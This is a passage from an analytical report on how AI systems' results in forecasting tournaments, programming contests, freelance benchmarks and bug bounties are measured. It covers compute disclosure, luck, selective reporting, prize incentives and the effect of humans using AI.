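The second step could matter a lot for questions on topics such as a published petrol price, because the bot can read the latest figure from the source that Metaculus will use to resolve the question. But nobody has tested the bot with parts removed, and *FutureEval Spring Results* doesn't claim that any particular part made it win.

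Surveys of bot makers give weak evidence about which parts help. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* correlated 33 features of up to 42 bots with their average scores in spring 2026. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation (0.42), followed by checking similar questions or prediction markets (0.34), reading web pages directly (0.33) and hours of development (0.32). Team size had almost no correlation with score (0.02).

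None of these correlations is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Four of the 33 features passed the usual 5% threshold, but one or two would be expected to pass by chance even if none had any effect. In the previous season's survey, the correlation for development time was only 0.08. Prize winners had to answer the spring survey and other developers didn't, so successful bots are overrepresented in the sample. A developer with more money may also buy a better model and spend longer on the harness, which makes it hard to tell which raised the score.

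If the correlation with checking markets is real, it would suggest another form of human help, because market prices reflect the judgement of the people who trade.

Bot developers tend to recommend simple designs. *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* lists "Simplicity beats complexity" as its first theme, but warns that many developers had been unable to test their opinions properly. A complicated bot can still win, as GreeneiBot2 did with its long list of research tools. Some engineering only prevents mistakes. The developer of the best open-source bot reported losing 80 points on one question because of a units error, and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

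### Mixed teams of people and AI

The ICFP Programming Contest lets teams be any size and use any tools, including AI. In 2025, entrants had to map an unknown maze from ambiguous hints, using as few queries as possible. The winner, Team Unagi, used Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and the best versions are kept. Takuya Akiba, a team member who works at Sakana AI, describes how the team used it in Akiba (2025).

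The team had already decided to express everything it knew about the maze as one large logical formula. A standard program called a SAT solver then searched for a maze that satisfied the formula. This worked but was too slow for large mazes. Many different formulas can describe the same maze, and some are much easier for the solver than others.

ShinkaEvolve started from the team's code and tried 320 versions, optimizing only for the solver's speed, at a cost of about $60. The time for an 18-room maze fell from 2.86 to 0.44 seconds, and for a 24-room maze from 127 to 13 seconds. The speedup also made it practical to solve mazes with 30 rooms.

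The most useful change was to split one decision into two. The original formula encoded in one step that door 1 of room A led to door 2 of room B. The improved formula first encoded that door 1 of room A led to room B, then the exact door, so the solver could settle which rooms were connected before working out which doors connected them. Team members later used the same idea by hand in a solver for other problems.

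People chose the method, wrote the first version and decided what to measure, while the AI found an improvement they had missed. Akiba says the speedup contributed significantly to the team's score, but nobody knows where the team would have finished without it. The win shows that AI can help strong programmers on a hard new problem, but is little evidence of how well the AI would have done alone.

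Upwork's experiment measured AI agents' work with and without human help. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three agents 322 jobs already completed on the marketplace. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 requirements for each job, such as a word count or the columns of a spreadsheet. A job counted as complete only if the agent's work met every requirement marked critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer usually explained which requirements it had missed, and the agent tried again.

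| Model | Completed alone | Completed after feedback | Share of second attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork announced this as an increase of "up to 70%", which is GPT-5's relative gain. In absolute terms, GPT-5 completed about 14 more jobs in every 100. Some of that gain might have come just from giving the agents a second try. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of the feedback, because they didn't test a second try without comments. The feedback was also unusually direct, since it listed the grading items the agent had failed, whereas a real client might say only that the work wasn't quite right.

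Human help also takes time. Reviewers typically spent about 20 minutes on each round of feedback, according to eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans*. At the success rates in the table, each extra completed job took about 86 minutes of expert time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 105 minutes with GPT-5. The help is worthwhile only if an expert would need longer to do the job from scratch. Many of the jobs may have been quick for an expert, because nearly all cost less than $500 and Upwork had chosen simple ones, a kind that makes up less than 6% of the value of work on its marketplace. Newer models would presumably need less help with these jobs, and human help might now add more on harder ones.

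### How much computing power did the entrants use?

Contest rules usually limit time and submissions but not the computing power behind an AI entrant. If two systems both work for five hours, one may use a thousand times as much computing power as the other. The companies with the best results have disclosed the least about how much they used.

| AI entrant | What its developers or testers disclosed |
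|---|---|
| ALE-Agent, contest 058 | 4 hours, 4,773 model calls, about $1,300 |
| ShinkaEvolve, ICFP contest 2025 | 320 trials, about $60 |
| Nvidia, IOI 2026 | Up to 1,800 programs per problem |
| Remote Labor Index agents, July 2026 | Up to 24 hours, $50 or $150 and one data-centre GPU per project |
| Google, ICPC 2025 | An "advanced version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, no compute figure |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | Several models and no special harness, no compute figure |
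| OpenAI, AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | According to The Decoder, a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness, no compute figure |

A small harness can still use a lot of computing power, because a short program can start ten thousand model runs as easily as ten. OpenAI said it used no special harness at the ICPC, but that doesn't show how long its models reasoned or how many solutions they wrote.

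Extra computing power can raise scores even when the model and harness stay the same. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered eight models twice, once with standard reasoning and once with more. The version with more reasoning scored higher all eight times. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of that would be $(1/2)^8$, or about 0.4%. That figure assumes the eight comparisons are independent, which they aren't fully, because all the bots answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without it. A year earlier the pattern was less consistent, and OpenAI's o3 did worse with more reasoning.

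Bot makers' spending also suggests, though weakly, that more computing power helps. In autumn 2025, prize winners averaged about 28 model calls per question, and the others averaged 7. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower half of the winners spent about $0.50. In spring 2026, the correlation between cost and score was only 0.17. At $1.40 per question, forecasting all 327 of that season's questions would have cost about $460, so money is hardly a barrier to entering a strong bot.

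ALE-Agent cost $1,300 for a four-hour contest, or $325 an hour. If a human expert in such problems charged $100 an hour, she would cost $400 for the contest. A client could hire her for 13 hours with the same $1,300, and a heuristic program usually keeps improving when its author has more time. ALE-Agent won under the same time limit as its human competitors, but it might have lost to someone with 13 hours. This comparison leaves out the cost of building ALE-Agent and the years the expert spent learning her trade.

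The same reasoning shows why OpenAI's missing figures matter. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score in the 2026 heuristic final. Three more eight-hour days would cost $2,400 at the same rate. If OpenAI's run cost $500, its system was better and cheaper than an expert, but if it cost $100,000, a client who could wait until the following week would do better to hire a person. A government or large company with an urgent problem could still pay that much, and the price of running a given model tends to fall.

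Equal hardware would be hard to define, because people don't think on a computer. The three students in an ICPC team share one machine, but they use it mainly to write and test code, while an AI entrant also needs computers to think. AtCoder runs every submitted program under the same limits, so extra hardware helps an AI entrant write and test more programs before submitting, but doesn't make its final program run faster. Publishing the cost of each run would be more practical than equalising the hardware, and would let readers judge whether the result was worth the money.

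### Should the result count for the model or the whole system?

One view is that it is fairest to evaluate the whole system, because that is what people use. A company under attack doesn't care whether the model or the harness found the security flaw in its network, and a client cares only about the finished work and its price. Testing a model without good tools can also understate its ability, so the Center for AI Safety now uses the strongest commercial harness for each model family.

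The opposing view is that a claim about a model requires keeping everything else the same. The Remote Labor Index's July results can't fully meet this standard, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had different harnesses and spending limits. UpBench comes closer, since all three agents used the same simple harness with no web access. But a shared harness may still suit one model better than another. Claude Sonnet 4 completed twice as many jobs as GPT-5 on UpBench, which could mean that it was better at the work or that the harness suited it.

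Which view is right depends on the claim. A win by any system is enough to show that AI can now win a certain contest, as long as the description includes the people and money the system needed. If XBOW's results depend on staff who review every finding, the wages of those staff are part of its cost. To show that one company's model is better than another's, or that models have improved over a year, researchers need to hold the harness and budget as constant as they can, and ideally repeat the comparison with a second harness.

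Metaculus shows that a live platform can rank whatever outside developers build for its tournaments while also tracking the models separately, by running in-house bots on the same questions. AtCoder could do something similar by asking each AI entrant to submit a second entry that uses the same model with a simple public harness and a fixed budget. The difference between the two scores would show how much the developer's own harness and extra spending had added.

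## How far do luck, choice of contest and prizes distort the results?

Luck can easily decide which of two closely matched entrants comes first, but it is unlikely to explain a margin as large as OpenAI's in the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final. Selective reporting is harder to correct for, because outsiders rarely know which contests a company avoided or which results it did not publish. In forecasting tournaments, a prize for first place also encourages entrants to claim more certainty than they have.

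### How many questions it takes to separate two good teams

In spring 2026, the Pro team led the bot team by an average of 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a margin of error of 3.62 points. That margin is about 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is 1.83 points. Multiplying by $\sqrt{99}$ gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for the difference between the teams on each question, more than 14 times the average lead.

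Suppose the Pros really are better by $d = 1.25$ points. To have an 80% chance of confirming this at the 5% significance level, Metaculus would need

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}650 \text{ questions}$$

With 99 shared questions in each tournament and three tournaments a year, collecting enough questions to detect a small gap would take more than five years, and the bots would be very different by then. If the Pros answered all of the roughly 300 questions in each tournament, it would take just under two years. Detecting a true gap of 5 points would take only about 100 questions. The spring comparison was therefore large enough to detect a substantial lead for either side, but had little chance of detecting a small one.

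The same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives a standard deviation of about 42 points. The two teams' forecasts have presumably become more alike since then, which reduces the effect of luck on each question.

Luck matters so much in forecasting because moderate errors worsen the average score only slightly. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a perfect forecaster with one who is always 10 percentage points off, on events that have a 50% chance of happening. Under squared error, being 10 points off adds an average of only 0.01 per question to the imperfect forecaster's penalty, while luck moves it up or down by 0.1 per question. The imperfect forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400.

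MacKay applies this to his own win in a World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York. Over 64 matches, he would have needed a lead of roughly 0.02 to be fairly sure he was the best forecaster. He won by 0.002 and concludes that he probably got lucky.

### The best of 173 equal bots

A crowded contest produces impressive scores even if nobody in it is better than anyone else. In Metaculus's spring tournament, most of the top ten bots had a margin of error of around 4.3 points on their average score, or a standard error of about 2.2. If all 173 bots had been equally skilled, each bot's true average peer score would have been zero. The luckiest of 173 independent results is, on average, 2.7 standard errors above the mean, so the top bot would have been expected to score about 5.9 points by luck alone. Many of the bots run on the same models and read the same news, so their results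 aren't fully independent, and the real figure is probably nearer five.

The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points, so it was almost certainly much better than the average bot. It is far less clear whether it was the best, because Preseen-Atlas averaged 18.3 and the 0.6-point difference is small compared with either bot's margin of error.

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that even the best forecasters can lose to less accurate ones when a tournament has many contestants. He simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, the more accurate one usually won. With all 300, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best contestants made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score. Less accurate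 contestants varied more in their forecasts and scores, and a few scored better than the best because their errors happened to be in the direction of what occurred.

The effect weakened when Aldous made everyone less accurate. With errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, though the winner was still often outside the top few. He also assumed that contestants' errors are independent, which he considers unrealistic because real forecasters rely on the same evidence. His result is therefore a reason not to read too much into one first place, but it doesn't estimate how often the wrong bot wins on Metaculus.

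The same arithmetic shows why Metaculus was right not to pick its bot team by scores on the 99 questions that both the bots and the Pros answered. On so few questions, a single bot's score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The top ten of 173 equally skilled bots would have averaged about 7 points above the rest through luck alone, and their team forecast would have kept much of that lead. The advantage is several times the gap Metaculus was trying to measure.

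Choosing the bots by their scores on the other 198 questions also favoured lucky ones, but a lucky guess about Tesla's deliveries does not make a bot more likely to be lucky on an unrelated question, so its score on the shared questions is an unbiased measure of its skill. The method would work less well if questions in the two sets depended on the same event, because one lucky guess could then count in both.

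Avoiding this bias also requires fixing the size of the team in advance. Metaculus tried other sizes and found that a team of four bots scored highest against the Pros, but it kept ten bots in its main result. Using the four-bot team instead would have brought the bias back.

Programming contests have fewer tasks, and luck comes mostly from which problems the organisers set. No program passes a full set of hidden tests by a lucky guess, so a solved problem is solid evidence of ability. The same kind of luck affects the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where pupils get six problems worth 7 points each, usually two easy, two medium and two hard. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the 2025 contest had only one hard problem. An AI system that could solve every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would normally score 28 out of 42. In 2025 it could have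 scored 35, the same as the systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Choosing the contest, the ranking and the announcement

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of winning any contest it enters. After ten contests, the chance that it has won at least one is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. If its developer announces only victories, the public will probably hear that the AI won a contest but not that it lost nine or so others. Ten developers with one such entry each would produce the same headline just as often, even if none of them hid a loss.

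A developer can also skip contests it expects to lose. OpenAI entered only the heuristic division of the AtCoder finals in 2025 and came second. According to Understanding AI, its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, which they won a year later. The 2025 results therefore covered only the event AI was better at.

Some poor results are public, such as OpenAI's at the 2024 informatics olympiad and ALE-Agent's in an early AtCoder contest. Documented cases of a company withdrawing an AI from a contest are hard to find, which could mean either that withdrawals are rare or that companies don't mention them.

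The clearest evidence of selective disclosure comes from Chatbot Arena, a live ranking website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, which works like a Codeforces rating, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. Experiments on the site itself also found that entering several versions helped, even when the underlying models were identical.

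The same thing could happen in a forecasting tournament. If a developer entered two equally good bots in the spring tournament and quoted only the better result, luck would raise the quoted score by about 1.2 points on average, or about 3.4 points with ten bots. Metaculus's general rules allow one entry per competition and disqualify anyone who enters more, but individual competitions can set different rules. Preseen had two bots in the spring top ten, both under its own name, so anyone can see both results.

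Even when all the results are available, a developer can choose which ranking to quote. XBOW's first place, for example, was in HackerOne's US ranking by total points. The ranking was accurate, but a reader who saw nothing else would overestimate the system, because its average impact per bounty was less impressive.

AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) depend heavily on who reports the marks. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that there were no formal rules for AI entrants in 2025, and contrasts this with the treatment of pupils, whose marks are published even when they score zero on a problem. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing power they had used.

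The process was stricter in 2026. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the pupils had finished, had to answer within a set period and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, were the first to announce results, and both had perfect scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) covers Xiaohongshu under its English name.

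Official marking makes those two scores much more credible than a company's marking of its own work. But it doesn't show how the other entrants did, because a company with a disappointing mark has little reason to announce it. In a quick, informal test, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all of them scored 42 out of 42. If his marking was right, perfect scores were common among the best models that year, and selective announcement did little to exaggerate what they could do.

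### Sponsors and unreleased models

OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in 2025 and 2026, when its own system was competing there in an exhibition. A sponsor might influence the rules, the choice of division or the publicity. It could also decline to compete in a year when it expected to lose, leaving no result to report.

There is no sign that OpenAI influenced the problems or the scoring, and some of the arrangements, such as the choice of heuristic problem, favoured the human contestants. According to AtCoder, the award for beating the AI was 600,000 yen, on top of the 1,000,000 yen for first place. In the algorithm division, a program either passed the tests or failed them, so a sponsor could do little to affect the score once the contest had started. OpenAI's sponsorship is a good reason to want the terms of the exhibition published, but it gives little reason to doubt that the company's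 system solved all five problems.

Results from unreleased models are also hard to check. OpenAI did not say which model came second in 2025, and an experimental model solved the last problem at the 2025 ICPC finals. Outsiders could not rerun either model to see whether it would do as well again, or tell how many other versions OpenAI had tried before choosing it. More is known about the 2026 system, because its model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released the same week.

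An unreleased model's result shows what its developer can already do in private, which can give the public an early warning of what is coming. But customers who buy the current product may not get the same performance.

### What one public win can show

A single well-documented win shows that AI can do a task, no matter how many failures came before. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm final, so AI can solve problems that hard. In forecasting, one win proves much less, because someone has to come first even if all the entrants are equally good.

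A single win does not show how often a system would succeed. Even if a developer announces one attempt in advance and wins, a true success rate as low as 5% is still consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Two wins in two announced attempts raise that lower limit to 22%, and three in three to 37%. The margin of victory can provide further evidence. OpenAI scored nearly twice as many points as the best human in the algorithm final, and a system that usually lost to such people would be unlikely to beat them by that much.

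How much the success rate matters depends on the use. An attacker trying to break into a company's network can keep trying, and a system with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. A client who pays for each attempt and has to check every result could not work with that system. A single success is therefore better evidence of danger than of commercial value.

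### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Metaculus's scores reward honest probabilities on average, but a forecaster who wants to come first may not care about the average. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question and two forecasters, here called Dana and Erik. Dana believes that an event has an 80% chance, Erik says 90%, and whoever scores better gets the whole prize.

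If Dana honestly says 80%, Erik's forecast will be better if the event happens, so she wins only if it doesn't, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead says anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she considers 80% likely. The table compares her options. The last column uses Metaculus's baseline score, on which a forecast of 50% always scores zero.

| Dana's forecast | Her chance of winning the prize | Her expected score |
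|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | +28 |
| 91% | 80% | +20 |
| 99% | 80% | −34 |

By exaggerating slightly, Dana quadruples her chance of the prize but lowers her expected score by 8 points. She usually won't know exactly what Erik will say, so she may go well above 91% to be safe. The organiser then gets a worse forecast than if she had reported what she actually believes.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model this situation more generally, with forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival. They find that such forecasters should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1. They also show how someone who receives these exaggerated forecasts could adjust for this, but that person would need a good idea of how much each forecaster wants to win.

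At least one real winner has described doing something similar. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the website Kaggle to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. He said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which is not necessarily the most accurate one.

The right tactics also change during a contest. MacKay says forecasters just behind the leader have a reason to gamble on the last few matches, while the leader has a reason to play safe. When he was ahead at York, he made his forecasts more cautious and found that they nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which his head of department, in second place, had been using all along.

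In a co-written forum post, the forecaster Nuño Sempere adds that prizes for the top few distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. A forecaster who habitually exaggerates will almost certainly lose more points than they gain by it over hundreds of questions, but the habit may well help over ten.

It is unknown whether developers tune their forecasting bots to exaggerate. They have some reason to, since first place brings publicity that may be worth more to a startup than its share of a $50,000 prize pool. But exaggeration lowers a bot's expected score, so if the best bots exaggerate, the comparison with the Pros understates how well those bots could forecast.

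### How prizes and rankings reward volume

Metaculus divides the prize pool among entrants in proportion to the square of their total peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes proportional to the total itself would have been too evenly spread to reward the best forecasters properly. When Metaculus applied the squared rule to its past tournaments, the best forecaster received an average of 21% of the pool and the top ten together received 73%.

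This rule makes small differences in luck less important. In the spring, GreeneiBot2 scored 5,442 points and Preseen-Atlas scored 5,293. Squaring those totals makes first place worth only about 6% more than second.

Squaring still rewards gambling a little, because an unusually good result gains more than an equally bad one loses. For a bot that averages 15 points per question with a standard deviation of 37, roughly the figures for a good bot in the spring, luck raises the expected square of its total over $n$ questions by a fraction of about $6.1/n$. That is 2% with 300 questions but 61% with 10. This is why Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper", meaning that reporting true beliefs is very nearly the best strategy, only for tournaments with enough independent questions. Metaculus can also give less weight to closely related questions.

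As in the Metaculus Cup, skipped questions count as zero, and squaring the totals makes skipping cost even more prize money. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* gives an example with 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. One forecaster always scores 40 points, a second is just as good but joins halfway through, and a third always scores 10. Their totals are 1,200, 600 and 300. After squaring, the first forecaster gets about $760 and the second about $190, a quarter as much for answering half as many questions.

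In the spring bot tournament, futuresearch and winstonBot had averages high enough for the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st because they had answered only 51 and 137 questions.

Metaculus has a good reason to rank bots by total score: ranking by average would tend to favor bots that had answered a few questions and been lucky. If 173 equally skilled bots each answered 51 questions, the luckiest would average about 14 points, compared with about 6 if they answered nearly every question. A total is a fairer way to award a prize, but judging which bot forecasts best requires looking at the average, its margin of error and the number of questions together.

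Peer scores also make fraud possible. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how a forecaster could use puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, lowering the average that Metaculus compares her with. Everyone else who answered those questions would benefit too, so she would mainly gain on rivals who had skipped them. The rule against multiple entries forbids such accounts.

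### Remedies and what they cost

Announcing entries in advance is the easiest way to keep developers from hiding failures. AtCoder named OpenAI as the exhibition opponent on its pages for both 2026 finals beforehand, so a defeat would have been as public as the victory. A fuller announcement would also include the system's version, its budget and the ranking the developer intends to quote. Some companies would then stay away, particularly if they didn't want to reveal an unreleased model or risk an embarrassing loss. Ginsburg calls Nvidia's run on the 2026 informatics olympiad prospective because it took place during the contest, but that timing protects against selective reporting only if outsiders knew about the run beforehand.

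A developer can still rehearse on old contests and enter a new one only when it expects to win. This selects a strong system on one set of tasks and then measures it on another, as Metaculus does when it chooses bots on separate questions. The public result will therefore be a fair measure of that system, though not of AI systems in general.

Reporting every attempt would also reveal failures in unannounced attempts. Platforms can require this more easily than readers can request it, because platforms already have the records. Chatbot Arena could publish the score of every version a company tests, and the IMO could publish all the AI marks alongside the pupils'. The drawback is again that companies may move to a platform with looser rules. They can also avoid reporting a failed attempt by calling it a test.

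The best way to measure how often a system wins is to enter it in many contests. ALE-Agent won one contest, but Sakana AI calculated that its record over all its contests would place it 66th. Ten contests at $1,300 each would cost $13,000, which most developers could afford, but they would give only a rough estimate. A system that won seven of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Ten suitable contests may also take a year or more, by which time the developer will probably have changed the model. Running the same system several times on one contest's problems, as Nvidia did, is quicker. It measures how much the system's results vary, but not whether those problems happened to suit it.

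Prizes that reward honest forecasts are the hardest to design. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first result, so that nobody can gamble according to their current rank. But forecasters then can't update on news, and the rule would not have stopped Dana, who had a reason to exaggerate before any results were known. An organiser could instead pay everyone in proportion to their score, which removes the financial reason to exaggerate but means many small payments and less publicity than one large prize.

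Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty the strictly best choice unless it picks the winner partly at random. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance. With $n$ forecasters, each has a chance of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}\right)$$

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. Under this rule, Dana's chance of winning is 50.5% if she honestly says 80% and 48.7% if she says 99%, so she no longer gains by exaggerating.

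In this lottery, however, skill counts for very little, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$. In a tournament with 173 bots, even a perfect forecaster would win only 1.2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but the spring tournament was far too small. With its 297 questions, an average bot would win 1.7 lotteries, and one that scored 0.05 better per question would win 1.8. Metaculus would also have to give up its logarithmic score, which has no lower limit and so can't be converted into these lottery chances. For a tournament of that size, squaring the total scores, as Metaculus does, seems a better compromise, because it leaves only a small incentive to exaggerate and still gives most of the money to the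 entrants who did best.

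## What happens to the human yardstick when the human competitors use AI too?

An AI entrant's rank depends on who else competes, and by 2026 most bug hunters on HackerOne and an unknown number of contest programmers were also using AI. An AI system can therefore improve and still fall in rank. Contest organisers have responded by banning AI, and bug bounty programmes by favouring hunters with good records, so a rank in 2026 isn't quite equivalent to the same rank in 2024. Comparing AI with unaided people is still possible, but it now takes supervision, money or old data.

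### How an AI can improve and still lose places

An AI entrant that performs like a contestant rated 2,400 on Codeforces should finish about 92nd among 1,000 people who all perform at 2,000. Suppose that a year later it has improved to 2,500, but 300 of the people now work with a similar AI and also perform at 2,500. The AI entrant can expect to lose to half of those 300 and to about 5% of the other 700, which puts it around 188th. Anyone who followed only its rank would think it had become much worse.

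Ratings can also drift, because they only measure contestants against each other. Suppose 1,000 contestants all have a rating of 2,000, and 100 of them secretly start using AI that lifts their performance to 2,400. In the next round, an honest contestant can expect to finish about 541st instead of 500th, and she loses about 7 points under the Codeforces formula. Honest contestants keep losing points until the AI users are rated 400 points above them. If the site's average stays at 2,000, the AI users end up at 2,360 and the honest contestants at 1,960. An AI that would once have been rated 2,400 is now rated 2,360, even though it hasn't changed.

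A drift of 40 points hardly matters for a system that beats everyone easily. But if half the accounts were automated, the drift would be 200 points, and a new model could be 200 points better than last year's and still get the same rating.

### How many bug hunters use AI?

BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* reports that 70% of researchers in HackerOne's 2025 survey already used AI tools. In summer 2026, HackerOne (2026) surveyed 408 active researchers. Zorz reports that 85% said they were building their AI skills and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. For 72%, the fastest-growing category was flaws that depend on how a business operates. These figures are self-reported, and "building AI skills" could mean anything from running a team of agents to taking a course.

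Wordfence, a company that pays for reports of flaws in WordPress software, asks about AI use in each report. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) shows the share of reports with declared AI help rising from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. Wordfence pays the same whether or not AI was used, so its bug hunters have little reason to lie. But when the curl project asked the same question on its form, three or four people said they had used AI and then the admissions stopped, according to the Linux news site LWN. The true share at Wordfence may therefore be higher than 66%.

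HackerOne's payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but this doesn't show that people still matter, because HackerOne also pays for flaws that AI finds. If a hunter's agent does all the searching, the bounty still counts as a researcher's income. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026), HackerOne's CEO, Kara Sprague, puts the total for those six months at more than $47 million and argues that payouts would be falling if AI were pushing researchers aside. The company has a commercial interest in concluding that researchers are still needed.

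Payouts also grew much more slowly than the number of reports. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's Tony Lee says the number of reports across the industry rose by more than 100% after new AI models and tools came out in February 2026. If HackerOne's own volume doubled while its payouts rose 26%, it paid about 37% less per report. Sprague acknowledges that the growth was uneven and that easy findings now pay less.

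### The flood of AI-written reports

Some bug bounty programmes have had to change because they couldn't keep up with the reports they receive. Elastic, a software company that used to get 600 to 850 reports a year, saw a huge increase in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they end up closing as informative or not applicable. Lee writes that public programmes were affected more than private ones, and that programmes with open-source code received even more reports, partly because many hunters run AI scanners on the same code and report the same flaws.

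These duplicates make AI systems look worse than they are. If 20 hunters' tools find the same flaw, the bounty program accepts the first report and marks the other 19 as duplicates, even though every tool found a real flaw. A system as good as XBOW's was in 2025 would probably have a lower share of its reports accepted today.

The curl project's acceptance rate for vulnerability reports fell and then recovered. The project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 after a year of worthless AI-written reports, and returned to HackerOne in March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that 15 to 16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024 or slightly higher. He saw signs of AI help in almost every report, but said most were now very good. Ending the bounty removed the reward for guessing, but better models arrived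 in the same month, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from that change.

The acceptance rate doesn't measure how much the hunters' output had grown. Curl received reports at more than twice the rate of earlier years in 2025, and that rate about doubled again in spring 2026. The share confirmed was the same as in 2024, so hunters were reporting over four times as many real flaws. A hunter who still worked without AI could have fallen far behind the others without becoming any less skilled.

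The better reports exhausted the maintainers too. They stopped accepting reports for July 2026, and Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first high-severity one since 2023, which an Anthropic employee had found with the company's new scanner. So curl probably had several more flaws left to find when Claude Mythos Preview found only one earlier in the year, although some of the 22 may be in newer code. Since 26 October, curl has asked hunters to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess them. Stenberg says the team could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

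### How programmes now decide whose reports to read

GitHub, the code-hosting site, kept its bounties but now pays proven hunters much more than newcomers, with separate payment scales for the two groups on reports made from 27 July (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
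| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub wants hunters to earn more by submitting better reports rather than more of them. But seven low-severity findings, which pay $1,750 in total on the public programme, qualify a hunter just as one $10,000 critical finding does. A hunter whose AI tool is good only at finding minor flaws could therefore still qualify by submitting enough of them.

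The public programme also requires a minimum Signal, which is HackerOne's measure of average points per report. Hunters below the threshold can make up to four initial submissions while they establish a record. HackerOne now triages reports from hunters with good records first, and Sprague accepts that the others wait longer. These are sensible ways to protect staff, but they make rankings and earnings harder to interpret. A new AI entrant could no longer send GitHub hundreds of reports at once, and it might earn $5,000 for a high-severity flaw when an established rival would get $20,000.

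AI also does more of the checking. Wordfence uses several AI agents to speed up triage, where volume has risen 453% since October 2025. HackerOne has agents that look for duplicates and urgent reports, and Elastic set out to build one for the mechanical parts of triage. Human staff remain involved, but a bug bounty was useful as a test partly because the judge was independent of the AI. Sprague warns that a model grading its own work tends to agree with itself. If the hunter and the triage team use the same model, it could make the same mistake twice, much as the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index missed faults that human judges noticed.

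### Contest rules on AI

AtCoder has repeatedly extended its bans as AI improved. It once allowed AI in the upper division of its Regular Contest, according to AtCoder's *Announcement Regarding ARC's Division System*, but stopped when AI could solve many of the easier problems there. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) exempted the company's hardest series, the Grand Contest, because AtCoder planned to set only problems that AI couldn't solve. AtCoder banned AI there too in October 2025.

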